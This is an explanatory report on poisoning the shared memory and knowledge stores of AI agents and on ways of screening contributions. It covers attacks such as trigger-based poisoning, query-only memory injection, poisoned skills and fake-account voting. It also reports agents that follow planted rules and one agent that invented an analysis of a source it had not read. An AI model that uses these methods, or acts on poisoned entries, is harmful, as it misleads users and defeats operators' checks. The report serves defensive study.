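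The attacker may know very little about the system. Zou and colleagues tested two settings. In the harder one, the attacker can't read the store, query the model or examine the retriever. In the easier one, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic for systems such as Nvidia's ChatRTX, because anyone can download its default retriever.

Studies differ most in the access they assume an attacker has. Some attackers can write entries directly, such as an employee adding to a company's store or anyone editing a Wikipedia page that a store copies. Others can only chat with the assistant, which then writes entries based on the conversation. An attacker who isn't a user can leave text in an email or on a web page for someone's agent to read and save.

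### The retriever must return the entry and the model must follow it

Zou and colleagues worked out two conditions that a poisoned entry has to meet. Let $Q$ be the question the attacker has chosen, $R$ the false answer and $P$ the poisoned entry. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q; D \cup \Gamma) \qquad \text{LLM}(Q, P) = R$$

Here $D$ contains the honest entries, $\Gamma$ contains the poisoned ones, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the short list that the retriever returns. The first condition is that $P$ is on the list. The second is that the model gives the false answer when $P$ is the only entry it receives. Meeting the second condition makes the false answer more likely when honest entries are also on the list, but doesn't guarantee it.

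The conditions can conflict. An entry that only repeated Tom's question would rank very high but give the model no information, while one that argued well for the wrong limit might rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each poisoned text in two parts, one to make it rank high in retrieval and the other to support the false answer.

Attackers added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, without access to the retriever. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the attack produced the false answer 97% of the time. Five other attacks each succeeded less than 70% of the time. The models tested included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the exact rate is out of date.

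An attacker may need fewer than five texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results on several datasets than existing attacks.

### Why a large store gives little protection

In that experiment, the poisoned texts for a question made up about one in every 536,000. The proportion hardly matters, because the retriever ranks entries separately for each question. If it returns $k$ entries, it returns $P$ whenever fewer than $k$ others score higher:

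$$\#\{T : s(Q,T) > s(Q,P)\} < k$$

where $s$ is the relevance score and $T$ stands for any other entry. Entries about holiday leave or coffee machines score low on a refund question, so they don't affect the count. The shop could add a million of them without pushing Karel's entry off the list.

Karel's entry competes mainly with the few honest entries about refunds. An editing step like ShareMem's could merge those into one. It might also merge several copies of Karel's entry, but only if it identified them as copies.

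Many questions have no honest entry at all, and an attacker can pick a subject that nobody has written about yet.

### AgentPoison works only when a trigger appears

Someone would soon notice if the assistant gave everyone the wrong refund limit. Chen and colleagues made their attack harder to notice by tying it to a trigger, a word or phrase that the attacker chooses. The agent behaves normally until a request contains the trigger.

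The poisoned entries are examples of past requests that contain a trigger, each paired with the action the attacker wants. A program searches for a trigger that makes the embeddings of all requests containing it close to each other and far from those of ordinary requests. The retriever then returns the poisoned examples for requests with the trigger and rarely for others.

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, the hospital agent from the contamination experiments. Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the stores, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%. The introduction reports 82% for retrieval alone and 63% for the whole attack, and the 63% figure is the better measure of the danger.

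This attack is less suitable for Karel because he would need to write directly to the store and Tom would have to type the trigger. It would suit an attacker who makes the triggered request himself or can insert text into other people's requests.

### MINJA plants entries through ordinary requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or alter anyone else's request. They assume that all users share one memory, where the system saves past requests and the agent's reasoning as examples for later requests.

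The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, for example by fetching one patient's prescriptions when a doctor asks for another's. This is hard because the agent writes the reasoning that goes into memory, and the attacker has to get the agent to make the mistake itself.

The attacker asks about the first patient and includes a false explanation of why the second patient's records are the right ones. The agent accepts the explanation, and the system saves the agent's reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the explanation. The agent keeps making the mistake because it retrieves its earlier mistakes as examples. In the end, the memory contains a normal-looking question with faulty reasoning attached, and the retriever can easily match that question to a doctor's.

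The table shows how often the attacker's requests produced the faulty reasoning, and how often later requests from victims did so.

| Agent | Model | What the attacker changed | Attacker's requests | Victims' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | Patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | Medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping agent | GPT-4 | Product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
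| Shopping agent | GPT-4o | Product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Quiz agent | GPT-4 | Answer | 100% | 68.9% |
| Quiz agent | GPT-4o | Answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The shopping agent saved only tasks that its user judged successful, but the attacker was the user and could approve their own tasks. Performance on unrelated requests fell by 10 percentage points for the quiz agent but by less than 2 for the hospital and shopping agents, so other users of those two would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

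The test conditions favoured the attacker. EHRAgent's memory began with four entries, and the attacker could then ask 15 questions while honest users asked 50. None of the honest questions mentioned the targeted patient or medication, so no honest entry competed directly with the poisoned ones.

The attack also needs a system that automatically saves worked examples, which neither a team's cq server nor GitHub's Copilot Memory does.

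### Honest entries help if they resemble the question

Dong and colleagues repeated the attack with different numbers of honest requests, using three patients, medications or products for each dataset. The figures are success rates against victims.

| Dataset | 25 honest requests | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
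| Shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Adding more honest entries cut the attack's success rate by more than half on MIMIC-III but made little difference elsewhere. The researchers suggest this is because MIMIC-III questions are short and similar in form whichever patient they concern, so an honest question about one patient can outrank a poisoned question about another.

The shop's staff might get some of this protection if they all asked about refunds in similar words. The experiment had no honest entries about the same patient, so it can't show how much they would have helped. A hundred requests is also a small number for a shared memory in daily use.

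### An agent that saves more is easier to poison

Three studies from 2026 used newer models or more complete agents, but each tested an agent's own memory rather than one that many users share. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes shared memory and attackers who are users. Its attacker puts text in something the agent will read, such as a document or an email.

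The researchers identified four ways for such text to enter memory:

- The text tells the agent to save something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to keep useful information, and the text seems useful.
- The agent condenses a long conversation and includes the text in its summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

The tests comprised 3,240 cases on the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34.25% of cases on average, and Hermes did so in 66.67%. Once an agent had saved it, a later request on a related subject triggered the behaviour the attacker intended 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.70% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results suggests that about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of those on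 Hermes succeeded at both stages.

Both programs used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more readily and inserts its saved memory into every new session, which largely satisfies the first of Zou and colleagues' conditions. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it.

The type of attack closest to Karel's presents a false statement as an ordinary fact or policy and contains no command. OpenClaw saved 8.33% of these statements and Hermes saved 64.50%. A program that saved as little as OpenClaw might also have failed to save the real refund limit when Ines mentioned it.

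### Models differ in how readily they follow a poisoned memory

In 104 of the tasks in *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's memory already contained a malicious rule that linked a harmless-sounding phrase to a dangerous action, such as revealing a password or switching off security software. The user then made an ordinary request that included the phrase. These tasks did not test how a malicious rule gets into memory.

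Claude Opus 4.6 produced an unsafe outcome in four of 104 tasks (3.8%). The next best of the twelve models was Qwen3.6-Plus at 26.0%. The other ten all exceeded 35%, including GPT-5.4 at 38.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 67.3%. Opus 4.6 also completed the legitimate part of the request in 84.6% of tasks, more than any other model, so its low rate didn't come from refusing to work.

Opus 4.6 also judged all the results, including its own. Its lead of more than 20 points over every other model is probably too large for favouritism to explain entirely, but a different judge should confirm it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 35.6%, so not all of Anthropic's models are as resistant.

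Across the twelve models, the average unsafe rate was 42% when the malicious instruction came from memory and 9% when it came from outside content such as an email or web page. The tasks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that models are more likely to follow a malicious instruction when it comes from their own memory.

A model might resist these rules because revealing a password looks dangerous whatever the memory contains. It might still accept Karel's entry, because a refund limit of 2,000 euros looks like any other company policy.

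Li and colleagues also tested poisoned skills, which matter for stores that hold procedures. Moving the malicious steps from a skill's written description into its accompanying programs raised Kimi K2.5's unsafe rate from 29.4% to 82.4%. An agent that reads only a shared procedure's description can therefore miss what the procedure does.

### A long honest history mostly prevents retrieval

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one malicious instruction would affect an agent over a long series of tasks. (This team is different from the two Yang teams in earlier sections.) The agent encountered the instruction once, at the end of a tool result. The researchers then checked whether the agent carried it out in later tasks, for example by transferring ten dollars or recommending a particular hotel.

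They tested five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna. When all the tasks belonged to one field, such as banking, the poison affected 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. A second model then used feedback from practice runs to rewrite the instruction for each memory system, which raised the range to 9.3% to 46.3%.

To make the test more realistic, the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 honest conversations. The agent then worked through tasks from four fields and encountered the poisoned content in the first field.

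| Memory system | Runs in which the agent saved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

The danger looks very different in the third and fourth columns of figures. With Memora, the poison affected only about one later task in 19, but each run had an average of 21 later tasks, so nearly half of the runs included at least one success. An attacker who wants a bank transfer may need only one success, but the rate per task matters more if the aim is to spread a false refund limit to as many staff as possible.

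The honest history helped mainly by making the agent less likely to retrieve the poison. With Memora and A-MEM, it cut the poison's retrieval rate by more than 30 percentage points on the same tasks. When the agent did retrieve the poison, it followed it a little over 10% of the time, about as often as without the history.

These conversations helped even though they were mostly unrelated to the later tasks, whereas unrelated entries give little protection against PoisonedRAG. This is probably because PoisonedRAG's texts are written for one question and match it closely, while the poison in MemoryDojo had to be retrieved for many different tasks. Even loosely related entries can outrank a poor match. Also, when the memory is nearly empty, the retriever has little to return besides the poison. Karel's entry would be only about refunds, so a long history on other subjects would protect Tom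 much less than these figures suggest.

Newer models were still vulnerable to the same poison, but to different degrees. In the tasks from a single field, GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved the rewritten poison in every later task, but the poison affected 15.1% of them. GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved it in 72.2% of tasks, and it affected 46.3%.

The poison could also multiply. When an agent followed the instruction, it sometimes saved a record of having done so, which could mislead it later. With the rewritten poison, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these records. In a shared store, colleagues' agents could save such records under their own names, and deleting Karel's original entry would not remove them.

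### Attempts outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published "Manipulating AI memory for profit", a report on what they call AI recommendation poisoning. The title suggests a commercial motive, such as getting an assistant to promote a company's product. Yang and colleagues cite the report as evidence that a single malicious text can have lasting effects once an agent saves it. Dash and colleagues list it among real-world incidents, along with others involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock.

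Neither paper gives the number of people affected or makes clear whether criminals, companies or security researchers were responsible. Both papers are about text that reaches one agent's memory, so the incidents they cite probably involve personal memories. The incidents are evidence that commercial products are exposed to memory poisoning, but not that a contributor has poisoned a shared store for its other users.

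AgentCanary's materials come closer to a shared store. Li and colleagues built their 110 poisoned-skill tasks from what they describe as real malicious skills, 59 of which came originally from ClawHub, a public directory where people share skills for OpenClaw. These figures don't show how many users installed the skills or were harmed by them.

Without abuse figures from the operators of shared stores, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison one. A company that wants to poison personal memories has to reach each user's agent separately, but one entry in a public store could reach every agent that searches for buying advice.

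## How can a contribution be checked before it is stored?

Karel's false refund rule can't mislead Tom if the shop keeps it out of the knowledge store. Admission, the decision to let an entry in, is the operator's earliest chance to stop a false entry, but few systems treat it as a separate step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts 87 works that deal with validating entries, but most do so indirectly, by filtering what the retriever returns.

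An operator can check what an entry says, regardless of who wrote it, using methods that range from a few lines of code to a person's judgement. The simpler methods can handle every entry, but they miss more problems.

### Format and duplicate checks

A short program can reject an entry that is too long, lacks a required field or contains something that looks like a password. If the shop's form had required a location, Ines would have had to write "Brussels", which would have helped Rui. A program can also look for instructions to the model, but it won't catch Karel's entry, which is a plain statement of policy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past content screening.

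Removing duplicates stops repeated advice from crowding out other entries, but it does little about errors. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having six agents read invented sources, some of them false, and propose claims for a shared store over six rounds. An admission rule determined which claims were stored, and another model then answered a question using only the store. When the store held one false claim and no competing true one, this model repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time.

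Some runs used Mem0 as the store because it merges new claims with similar ones it already holds. It merged 67% of the claims admitted from Gemma's agents and 86% of those from Llama's. But the stores ended up with a false claim about as often as they did without Mem0. This happened in 62% of Gemma's runs with or without Mem0, and in 60% of Llama's runs with it, compared with 63% without it.

Programs that compare wording also miss paraphrases. Three of the admission rules required support from separate sources and treated near-identical texts as one source. They rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim but admitted most reworded copies. Overall, they admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. They would also have rejected Ines's rule, because nobody else had written it down.

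Better detection of copies wouldn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tried a rule that was given exact information about which sources had copied which. When two separate sources agreed on a claim, the rule admitted the claim in 95% of runs if it was false and 90% if it was true.

### Comparison with existing entries

The shop could hold back any new entry that conflicts with an existing one. This check might catch Karel's rule, which contradicts Ines's. It would also hold back Lisbon's limit of 300 euros if Rui tried to add it, and it would miss any false entry on a subject that nobody has written about.

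In a large store, just finding the conflict takes substantial work. CLAIRE, a system from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), uses language models to look for contradictions across all of Wikipedia. Earlier work had mostly compared pairs of sentences or searched within one document. CLAIRE shows possible contradictions to readers through a browser extension, but someone still has to work out which passage is wrong.

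Li and colleagues tested a check from A-MemGuard, a defence against poisoned memories. The check compares a claim with its cited sources and the most similar stored claims. It rejected 18% of false claims from Llama's agents, 1% from Gemma's and none from Qwen's or Claude's. The false claims came with sources that supported them, so they looked consistent. With Claude, the check also withheld a third of the true claims.

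Other systems combine several signals. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that scores each candidate for usefulness, reliability, redundancy, timeliness and how long it is likely to remain relevant. The program then adds the candidate, uses it to update an older entry or rejects it. Because the total is a weighted sum, a high score for usefulness could make up for a low one for reliability. A confident answer to a common question about refunds might score well even if it were false.

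### A search for outside evidence

A program or model can look outside the store for evidence that a contribution is true, for example in a company's documentation. This works best for public facts. It could catch a false claim about the maximum size of a Stripe payment, but it might also reject a true report of a fault that Stripe hasn't documented, which is the sort of knowledge a shared store is meant to hold.

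The quality of the evidence also matters. The best of the admission rules that Li and colleagues compared accepted a claim only if it had recent support from a source labelled as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. With this rule, the answering model gave the false answer in 6% to 9% of cases and the correct one in 58% to 65%. In one group of scenarios it never gave the correct answer, because those scenarios didn't supply the label. The rule also relies on the label being accurate. When the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as an official register document, the model gave the false answer in 70% of runs. If the shop used a similar rule, Karel could type up a fake policy and upload it as a company document.

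Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi in which larger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

### Running a procedure in a test environment

The operator can test a procedure on a copy of the system, where mistakes do no damage, before sharing it. The test should catch a refund procedure that crashes or pays the customer twice. SkillClaw used this kind of check in 2026, testing revised skills overnight and adopting only those that performed better.

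A test can only find the faults it was designed to detect. Karel's procedure for refunding 260 euros without a manager would pass, because the money would reach the customer. A malicious step triggered by a particular phrase would pass any test that didn't include the phrase. Chance also affects the results, as it may have done with SkillClaw's safety score, so a useless revision could easily pass a single test. Ines's rule can't be tested this way, since a fact about company policy can't be run.

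### Judgement by a language model

A language model can check a contribution's meaning, which the simpler checks mostly can't, and it costs far less than a human reviewer. Li and colleagues used each of their four models to select which of its own agents' claims to admit.

| Model | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.8% | 97.5% |
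| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.3% | 43.5% |

Two of the judges admitted nearly every claim. The other two were much stricter, but they were as strict with true claims as with false ones. This comparison may understate how well they judged, because agents often repeated claims they had read in the store, and rejecting a repeat loses no information. Answers were still correct in 78% of cases with Llama as judge, the best result for any rule with that model, and in 40% with Claude as judge.

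Judging whether a short text is true is hard, so some systems have the model do an easier check, which is whether the entry follows from the conversation it came from. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested this on 391 entries written by memory systems, of which 313 were supported by the conversation and 78 were not. Three models, each using three methods, accepted 84% to 97% of the supported entries but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones.

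In one unsupported entry, the system recorded that a woman was building a sports academy with the support of her social network. In the conversation, she only hoped to start an academy, and she described her social network as supportive in general, without linking it to the academy. Each part of the entry resembled something she had said, which made the combination hard to reject. When Liu and Zhao replaced such plausible passages with irrelevant ones in controlled examples, the models accepted at most 10% of invalid entries, down from between 65% and 88%.

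More thorough checking risked rejecting valid entries. About half of the entries seemed unsupported when the judge saw only the passages they cited, but a search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those. When the models also had to confirm four extra true details about valid entries, Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. Models supplied most of the study's reference labels, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

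Even a perfect check of this kind would admit Karel's rule, because he really did type it.

### Review by a person

A manager at the Brussels shop would reject Karel's entry immediately because she knows the refund limit. People can use knowledge that nobody has written down, and they can phone Ines to ask what she meant. In VerificAgent (Lin and colleagues, 2025), people audit candidate memories before the system makes them permanent.

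A reviewer is much less useful outside their own experience. The Brussels manager might reject Lisbon's limit because it looks like a mistake, and cq's reviewers can only judge whether a coding fix sounds right. People are also slow, so most stores can't have them read every contribution.

### New and local knowledge is the hardest to check

Almost none of these methods can distinguish Ines's true rule from Karel's false one if his arrives first. Both are short, correctly formatted and consistent with an empty store. No website lists the shop's refund policy, no code can be run to test it, and it isn't in a language model's training data. If the operator rejects whatever it can't confirm, the store will exclude the knowledge that the model lacks, but if it accepts unconfirmed entries, it will store Karel's rule too. The operator can learn which rule is true only from the manager or a policy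 document that Karel can't alter.

New facts about the wider world can be even harder to check, because the model may already have an outdated answer. TeachMe could reject an argument built on a user's correction if its model didn't rate the correction as true. That protects the system from nonsense, but it also prevents users from correcting the model where it is most confidently wrong. For example, SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026. A judge trained before then would have learned that the company was privately owned and might reject the news as an error.

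Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, which also reviews changes that readers suggest. Suggestions about the share sale went unanswered for weeks, but DiResta and Robertson found that reviews had stopped for every subject, including a second-division football club (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). The delay therefore isn't evidence that the model rejected a new fact.

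The operator can tell the judge to ignore its own knowledge and go by the evidence attached to the entry. That would help with SpaceX, where news reports are easy to find, but it would also make the judge easier to fool with a forged document.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a store receives 10,000 contributions, 2% of them are bad, and a filter catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Those rates would be excellent compared with those of the judges above.

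| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged entries are bad, or 27%. The filter is right about most entries, but there are 49 times as many good entries as bad ones, so a small error rate among the good ones produces more flags than a high success rate among the bad. In general, if $b$ is the share of contributions that are bad, $c$ the share of bad ones caught and $w$ the share of good ones wrongly flagged, then

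$$\text{share of flagged entries that are bad} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)w}$$

The flags become less reliable when fewer contributions are bad. If 0.2% were bad instead of 2%, the same filter would flag 517 entries, and only 18 of them, about 3%, would be bad.

If the operator rejects everything flagged, it loses 490 good entries to stop 180 bad ones. Those 490 will disproportionately contain new and local knowledge, because the filter tends to flag whatever it can't confirm. ShareMem's strict admission thresholds similarly left many websites with no entries.

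Alternatively, people can review the flagged entries. At five minutes each, 670 entries take about 56 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. Nearly three quarters of those 56 hours are spent on good entries, and reviewers who keep seeing good entries may start approving entries without much thought.

The 20 bad entries that get through are only 0.2% of what the store admits, but even one can affect Tom's answer if it is the best match for his question. An attacker can also keep rewording an entry until it passes. If each rewording of Karel's rule had an independent 10% chance of passing, he would have an 88% chance of getting at least one version in after 20 attempts.

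A filter with the same rates as Claude's judge in the table above would do no better than picking entries at random. It would withhold about 5,640 of the same 10,000 contributions, and 1.9% of those withheld would be bad. This isn't a forecast, because real contributions differ from invented test scenarios, but an operator should measure how many good entries a filter rejects before relying on it.

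### Review before or after publication

Wikipedia has for years checked some edits after they appear and others before. On most of its language editions, an edit appears at once, and volunteers patrol the list of recent changes and undo the bad ones. Some editions instead use FlaggedRevs, which holds back edits from newcomers and people without accounts, so readers see the last approved version until a trusted volunteer has reviewed the change. On German Wikipedia, editors earn automatic approval after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale.

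*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after they adopted FlaggedRevs. The number of bad edits readers could see, counted as edits that someone later undid, fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall and by 1.78 for edits made by people without accounts. A fall was almost inevitable, because reviewers could now reject an edit before it appeared.

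The side effects were smaller than many Wikipedians had feared. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations, but there was no clear drop in edits by newly registered editors or in total edits. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return, by about 2% in one group. The quality of submissions didn't clearly improve, so the prospect of review apparently didn't make people more careful. The study had no comparison group, because all 17 editions adopted the system, and it could have missed moderate effects.

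Review delays varied widely between language editions of Wikipedia. German Wikipedia had 19,994 reviewers, and half of the edits by people without accounts waited no more than two hours. On Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422 reviewers, the median wait was over 13 days. A delay that long would make a shared store useless for dealing with an online service that broke this morning.

Software can remove bad edits sooner on sites that publish edits before checking them. Wikimedia Phabricator, the project tracker for Wikipedia's software, lists nine editions with bots that undo suspicious edits automatically. In early figures, people reversed an average of 10% of the bots' decisions. This only roughly measures error, since vandals can restore their own edits. The operator can make a bot more cautious by raising the score at which it acts. For a newer tool, the tracker gives an error rate of about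 10% at a score of 0.65 and an estimated 1% at 0.87. The higher setting should leave more bad edits for people to find.

A model can review suggestions quickly before publication, but contributors depend on someone keeping the review queue running. On Grokipedia, half of all suggestions in the early months received a decision from Grok within about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two thirds of its own, though these rates don't measure how many decisions were right. The decisions stopped on about 24 April 2026. By August, DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions still waiting in their sample, and xAI hadn't explained why. They also found that a rewrite of the site in March had changed many past decisions in the public log from accepted to rejected, although the articles sometimes still contained the suggested edits.

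Publishing entries before checking them is riskier for a shared store than for an encyclopedia, because an agent may issue a refund seconds after reading a false rule, while a person who reads a vandalised article may notice and do nothing. It therefore seems right for a team's cq server to hold entries back by default. Stack Overflow for Agents relies more on reports after publication, which takes more risk to publish faster. The shop could combine the two approaches by letting Ines's own assistant use her rule at once and having everyone else's assistants wait until the manager approves it.

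### Admission as selection

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that governing a shared memory means selecting which candidate entries will last. They compare this to breeding, in which people choose which traits survive. Access control determines who may read or write, but a person or program must still decide which entries will shape everyone's future answers, and storing every entry makes that decision by default.

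A system can store every contribution, apply automatic tests, have software enforce principles that people wrote, or require a person's approval. None of these is best for every purpose. Automatic tests work for qualities that a program can measure, such as whether a procedure completes its task, but a system that selects only for those qualities may lose good judgement or useful differences between agents. Human reviewers can take judgement and differences into account, but they are slow, have biases and may not understand the subject.

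On this view, a filter's mistakes accumulate. If the shop's filter regularly admits advice about Stripe and rejects local rules, after a year the store will be full of things the model could have looked up elsewhere. Cuadros and colleagues recommend recording rejected and replaced entries as well as accepted ones, which would let the shop notice the pattern.

The argument doesn't depend much on its limited data, which come from one running system with eight principles, all approved by the system's operator, and 12 recorded events, two of which were still only proposals. Before the approval process existed, an automatically saved file had accumulated three false entries, but nobody counted how many entries had been at risk, so there is no error rate to compare with later. After the process was in place, an agent invented an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator then approved a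 new principle that agents should abstain rather than make things up. Cuadros and colleagues say these records don't show that human approval is better than automatic selection or no selection, and they call for a controlled comparison of the three.

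## How far can votes and contributors' records be trusted?

Ines's true refund rule and Karel's false one look equally plausible, but the two contributors may have different records. If Karel's earlier entries had often turned out wrong, or if several colleagues had confirmed Ines's rule, the system could favor her rule without knowing the refund policy. But an attacker can fake a good record and confirmations, and honest people can agree on something false.

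### Meta's test with helpers and trolls

In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with the public, not all of whom were trying to help. Crowdworkers who read a sample of the conversations rated 31% of people's messages as poor quality, and 42% of those (13% of the total) as rude or inappropriate.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test of how a system could learn from helpful users and ignore "trolls". The task was to train a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe. Each simulated user supplied about ten labelled messages. Helpful users labelled theirs correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

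The main filters all begin in the same way. The researchers divided the training messages into groups, trained a model on all the groups but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining group. When a prediction differed from the user's label, the filter treated the label as suspicious. It could then do one of several things:

- Per-message removal deletes every message with a suspicious label.
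- Per-user removal deletes everything from a user who has too many suspicious labels.
- Combined removal deletes the worst users' messages, then the suspicious messages from everyone else.
- A blended score rates each message partly on its own label and partly on the same user's other labels, and deletes the messages that score badly.

The table shows the classifier's error rate on new, correctly labelled messages.

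| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Per-message removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% |
| Blended score | 4% | 15% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad messages | 4% | 8% |

Ju and colleagues concluded that taking account of a user's whole record works best. This held for the two methods that also looked at single messages, but per-user removal on its own did worse than per-message removal, partly because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. Combined removal lowered the error rate and found 83% of the troll messages, but only 54% of the messages it deleted were troll messages, so it also removed a lot of good material.

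All the filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The error rate was 21% with no filter and 38% with per-user removal. Ju and colleagues suggest the filters failed partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. Karel would have the same advantage if he wrote about a subject nobody else had covered.

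The researchers also tested two of the methods on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. The blended score identified the bad messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone.

These filters cleaned training data. A classifier learns from all its examples together, so a few wrong labels among many right ones do limited damage. The model searches the shop's store for individual entries, so a single bad entry that survives the filter can determine Tom's answer.

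### How fake accounts change a majority vote

Instead of relying on Karel's record, the shop could ask his colleagues. Suppose five employees judge each new entry independently, and each is right 80% of the time. A false entry gets a majority only if at least three of them are wrong about it:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

The vote therefore accepts a false entry 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one employee deciding alone.

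Now Karel creates three fake accounts, called Sybils in the security literature, which accept everything. A majority of eight is five, so his entry needs only two honest voters to accept it by mistake, and its chance of acceptance rises to 26.3%.

| Fake accounts | Votes needed | Honest mistakes needed | False entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 2 | 26.3% |
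| 4 | 5 of 9 | 1 | 67.2% |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 | 100% |

A stricter voting rule makes it harder to insert a false entry but easier to block a true one. If the shop required seven votes out of eight and the three fake accounts still accepted everything, only 0.7% of false entries would pass, but 26% of true entries would be rejected. If Karel switched his accounts to rejecting everything, no entry could get seven votes.

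### Weighting raters by their accuracy

The votes don't have to count equally. If raters make their mistakes independently, and someone is right with probability $p$ on true and false entries alike, the best weight for their vote is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One rater of the first kind therefore outvotes three of the second. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

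To use these weights, the shop needs to know how accurate each rater is. It could test them on entries that a manager has already checked. If it has no such entries, it can use a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together:

1. Start by assuming that the majority is right about each entry.
2. Estimate how often each rater accepts entries that currently seem true, and how often they accept entries that currently seem false.
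3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each entry is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let $\pi$ be the share of all entries that are true, $s_i$ the rate at which rater $i$ accepts true entries, and $f_i$ the rate at which they accept false ones. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{i\text{ accepts}}\frac{s_i}{f_i}\;\prod_{i\text{ rejects}}\frac{1-s_i}{1-f_i}$$

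Karel's three accounts accept everything, so $s_i$ and $f_i$ are both 1. Their votes multiply the result by 1, so the accounts lose all influence after the first round.

Estimating the two rates separately is important because, if 98% of contributions are good, an account that accepts everything is right 98% of the time. A system that weighted votes by overall accuracy would give each fake account a weight of 3.89 and each honest employee only 1.39, so the three fake accounts would outvote all five employees every time.

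Karel could respond by having his accounts vote honestly on everything except his own entry, so that they would already have a high weight when they voted on it. If he controlled most of the accounts, he would have an even greater advantage, because the method would initially treat his votes as the probable truth and give honest employees less weight for disagreeing.

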